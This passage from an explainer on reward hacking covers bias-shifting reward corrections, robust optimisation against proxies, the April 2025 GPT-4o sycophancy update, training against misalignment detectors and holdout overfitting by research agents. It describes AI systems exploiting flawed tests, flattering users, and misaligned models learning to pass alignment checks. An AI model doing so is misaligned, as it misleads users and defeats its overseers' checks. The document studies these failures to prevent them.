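The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues propose that reward models also favour confident wording, so a policy that can no longer gain reward through length gains it through confidence. A length penalty also directly discourages cautious phrases because they add length. The experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from either effect. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and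 multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

They also prove that this blind spot is general. Any score calculated from a fixed collection of answers, even with access to every answer's true reward, can be identical whether a correction works, shifts the problem to another bias, or goes too far and removes something useful. The outcome depends on what the policy produces after training on the corrected reward, and the fixed collection may not contain those outputs.

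One published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models on a standard set of prompts. But that figure pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of those the bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers. With one reward model, best-of-*n* accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

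Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published reward corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. They recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-*n* or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. Even these tests can rule out a shift only to the features they measure.

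Reward repair is less exposed to this problem, because people compare whole runs of the newest policy. If one correction leads the policy to a new kind of bad behaviour, the next round of comparisons can reveal it. A developer who corrects a named bias once, using old outputs, has no later comparisons that could reveal such behaviour.

### Training against every plausible reward

A developer may not know which errors in the proxy a policy will exploit. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the true reward has a correlation of *r* with the proxy on a reference policy's outputs. Many rewards satisfy this condition, and their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

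The worst case has an exact formula. Let *G* be the rise in the average proxy score over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. If the policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, the true reward rises by at least

*rG* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *G*²)

standard deviations, and the method maximises this quantity. The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second is a charge for changes in behaviour that the rise in the proxy does not account for.

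With the faulty tests from the running example, *r* is 0.79. Suppose the policy learns to produce the one-in-a-thousand faulty patch half the time. The first term is then 3.1, but the second is 9.4, so the method would reject this policy despite its very high test scores.

The guarantee is also conservative when the improvement is real. With the original tests (*r* = 0.816), suppose the policy shifts the whole normal distribution of test scores upwards. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.36 when the shift is about 0.8 standard deviations, and no gain is guaranteed beyond about 1.4. If the tests' errors were harmless, stopping there would miss most of the possible improvement.

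In five simulated tasks, including one with language models, the new method's policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. This is partly because the new method trains on worst-case reward. On the true reward, the two methods did about equally well. One variant is less cautious because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

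There is not yet a principled way to choose *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in the traffic task to 0.9 in the insulin task. A developer could instead estimate *r* from expert readings of the reference policy's outputs, after correcting for noise in the readings. This would take little expert time because those outputs do not change during training.

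### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a new proxy disrupting a reward is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The facts come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update.

OpenAI trains such models on weighted reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The rollout finished on April 25th. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28th.

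Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a small A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive metrics despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI is less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

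To illustrate the suggested mechanism, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a non-flattering one on the primary reward, and two new training signals each give it an extra 0.2 points. With either signal alone, the flattering answer is still 0.1 points behind, so the policy avoids it. With both, it is 0.1 points ahead and training favours it, which testing each signal separately would not reveal.

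The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the reward now used. If users favor flattery in training, they will favor it in the test too. The expert testers gave more independent evidence, but there were few of them, nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and they reported impressions without scores to compare with the metrics.

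OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to run sycophancy evaluations and give hands-on testing more weight.

### The case for keeping a measurement out of training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the argument with a calculation. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues the goals its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned system will make it pass.

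If the developer adds the test to the training reward, almost every system will pass, and the share of aligned ones will probably stay near 10%. The developer could instead leave the test out of the reward, run it once at the end, and discard any system that fails. Aligned systems that pass and misaligned systems that pass would each make up 9% of all runs, so a system that passes would have a 50% chance of being aligned.

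Only 18% of systems pass the held-out test, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that does, and the other runs are wasted. The test also helps little when few systems are aligned to begin with. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter points out that the ideas may well succeed or fail together. If none of them works, discarding systems only delays accepting a misaligned one.

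A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that holding a test back is not always best. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned systems / pass rate of misaligned systems).

Training on the test lowers the ratio on the right but may raise the odds of alignment before the test. In the example, the ratio is 9 if the developer holds the test back. If training on the test lowered the ratio to 3, a system that passed would still be more likely to be aligned than under the held-back test, provided training raised the share of aligned systems above 25%. If training made the test useless, the share would have to exceed 50%. A developer who can afford only one run has even more reason to use the signal in training, because it could not train another system if the first failed the test.

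The reply also recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work, and applying it early, before the system is capable enough to fake the answer. Both posts use invented numbers, and nobody has measured how quickly real alignment tests lose their value under training. The posts agree that a test measures less well once a developer trains on it, but disagree about when that loss is worth accepting.

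#### What training loses

Holding back some expert readings of patches from training can reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly. Suppose patches come in 100 types, each with its own true quality and test error, and the reward model combines the tests with expert readings of each type. If the developer trains it on 1,000 readings, or ten per type, its scores correlate 0.935 with true quality. If the developer holds back 300 of them, the correlation falls to 0.920. The developer can then use those 300 to estimate the average quality of the trained assistant's patches with a standard error of 0.10.

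Training loses little here because the tenth reading of a type adds much less than the first, whereas the check has no readings until some are set aside for it. With only 100 readings in total, the correlation is already down to 0.845, and a check on 30 patches would have a standard error of 0.32, so it could detect only a serious failure. The developer might then do better using nearly all the readings in training and relying on a few close inspections, though that leaves the result largely unchecked.

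The developer should reserve expert time for after training rather than set aside finished readings. Readings of patches written before training show how good the old assistant was. Checking the trained assistant requires readings of patches it writes after training, which nobody can collect in advance.

### How a held-out set wears out

Many checks use a fixed set of tasks with trusted answers. The same set can score any number of systems without anyone collecting more trusted answers, but each use reveals some information about the set.

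If 1,000 models answer 1,000 yes/no questions at random, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 55% by luck. A developer could then reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000. The combined model would score about 79% on the same questions, but still 50% on new ones.

Ordinary development unintentionally has the same structure. A developer tries a change, keeps it if the score goes up, and tries another. Each decision depends on earlier scores, so the system gradually adapts to the chance features of that particular set. The damage is often far smaller than in the voting example, because developers choose changes they have other reasons to expect to work.

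AI research agents make the question more pressing because they can run experiments continuously. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent edits a training script, trains a model, gets its score on a validation set, and decides what to try next. After many rounds, the reported score can in principle be far better than the model's performance on new data.

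*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. The agents' scores on the evaluation set kept improving, but nobody could tell whether they had found better algorithms or memorised the recordings. The failure reports even included the expected answers. For a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the 258 recordings and removed the answers from the reports. The researchers themselves then scored the final programs on the hidden recordings.

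#### Fresh samples and limited queries

The surest remedy is to draw new tasks for each important decision. If new tasks are expensive, the developer can reserve one set for choosing between candidates and another for a single final measurement. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of research agents, similarly uses one set to guide the agents' search and another, hidden until the search ends, to select the final model. The agents never report their own scores. This arrangement can also show whether earlier systems got worse during long searches because they had adapted to the validation data or because their scores were noisy.

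Another remedy is to limit what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a reusable holdout, a mechanism that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each candidate, it compares the results on the training and held-out data. If they are close, the analyst learns only that the training result holds up. If they differ, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed allowance for such answers.

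Such mechanisms let a set last much longer. In the voting example, the false gain depends on the number of scores divided by the number of questions, so doubling the set only doubles the number of requests it can support. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that with these mechanisms the size needed grows only with the square root of the number of requests, so doubling the set quadruples that number. No efficient method can do much better in general. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that, for the reusable holdout, this limit applies only to candidates whose training results do not hold up.

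A simpler version is to report only whether a system passed and to allow a fixed number of attempts. The developer loses detail that would help to fix a failure, but the next system could also use that detail to adapt to the set.

#### Stopping when the proxy and the check diverge

During training, a check is most useful for deciding when to stop. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, subtracts the improvement on test data from the improvement on the validation data that guided the search. A positive difference suggests that the agent has adapted to the validation data, while a negative one suggests that the test data are harder.

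For the coding assistant, the comparison must allow for ordinary error. If training has not changed the tests' errors, a rise of 0.9 in the test score should come with a rise of about 0.6 in the average expert rating. With 100 fresh readings at each point, the standard error of the change is about 0.25. If the experts see no improvement at all, chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the developer should stop and read the patches.

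With ten such checks and an alarm at two standard errors, up to a fifth of healthy runs would trigger a false alarm. The developer should therefore respond to an alarm by taking more readings, and stop the run for good only if those agree. If the developer then returns to the checkpoint with the highest expert rating, that rating is again subject to the winner's curse, so the assistant's quality should be measured with another set of fresh readings before anyone quotes a figure for it.

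A check can also gradually become part of training without anyone intending it. If the developer adjusts the reward after each failure until the next version passes, the assistant eventually adapts to the check through those adjustments. It is then more honest to move the old check into the training data, where it can still be useful, and collect a new one.
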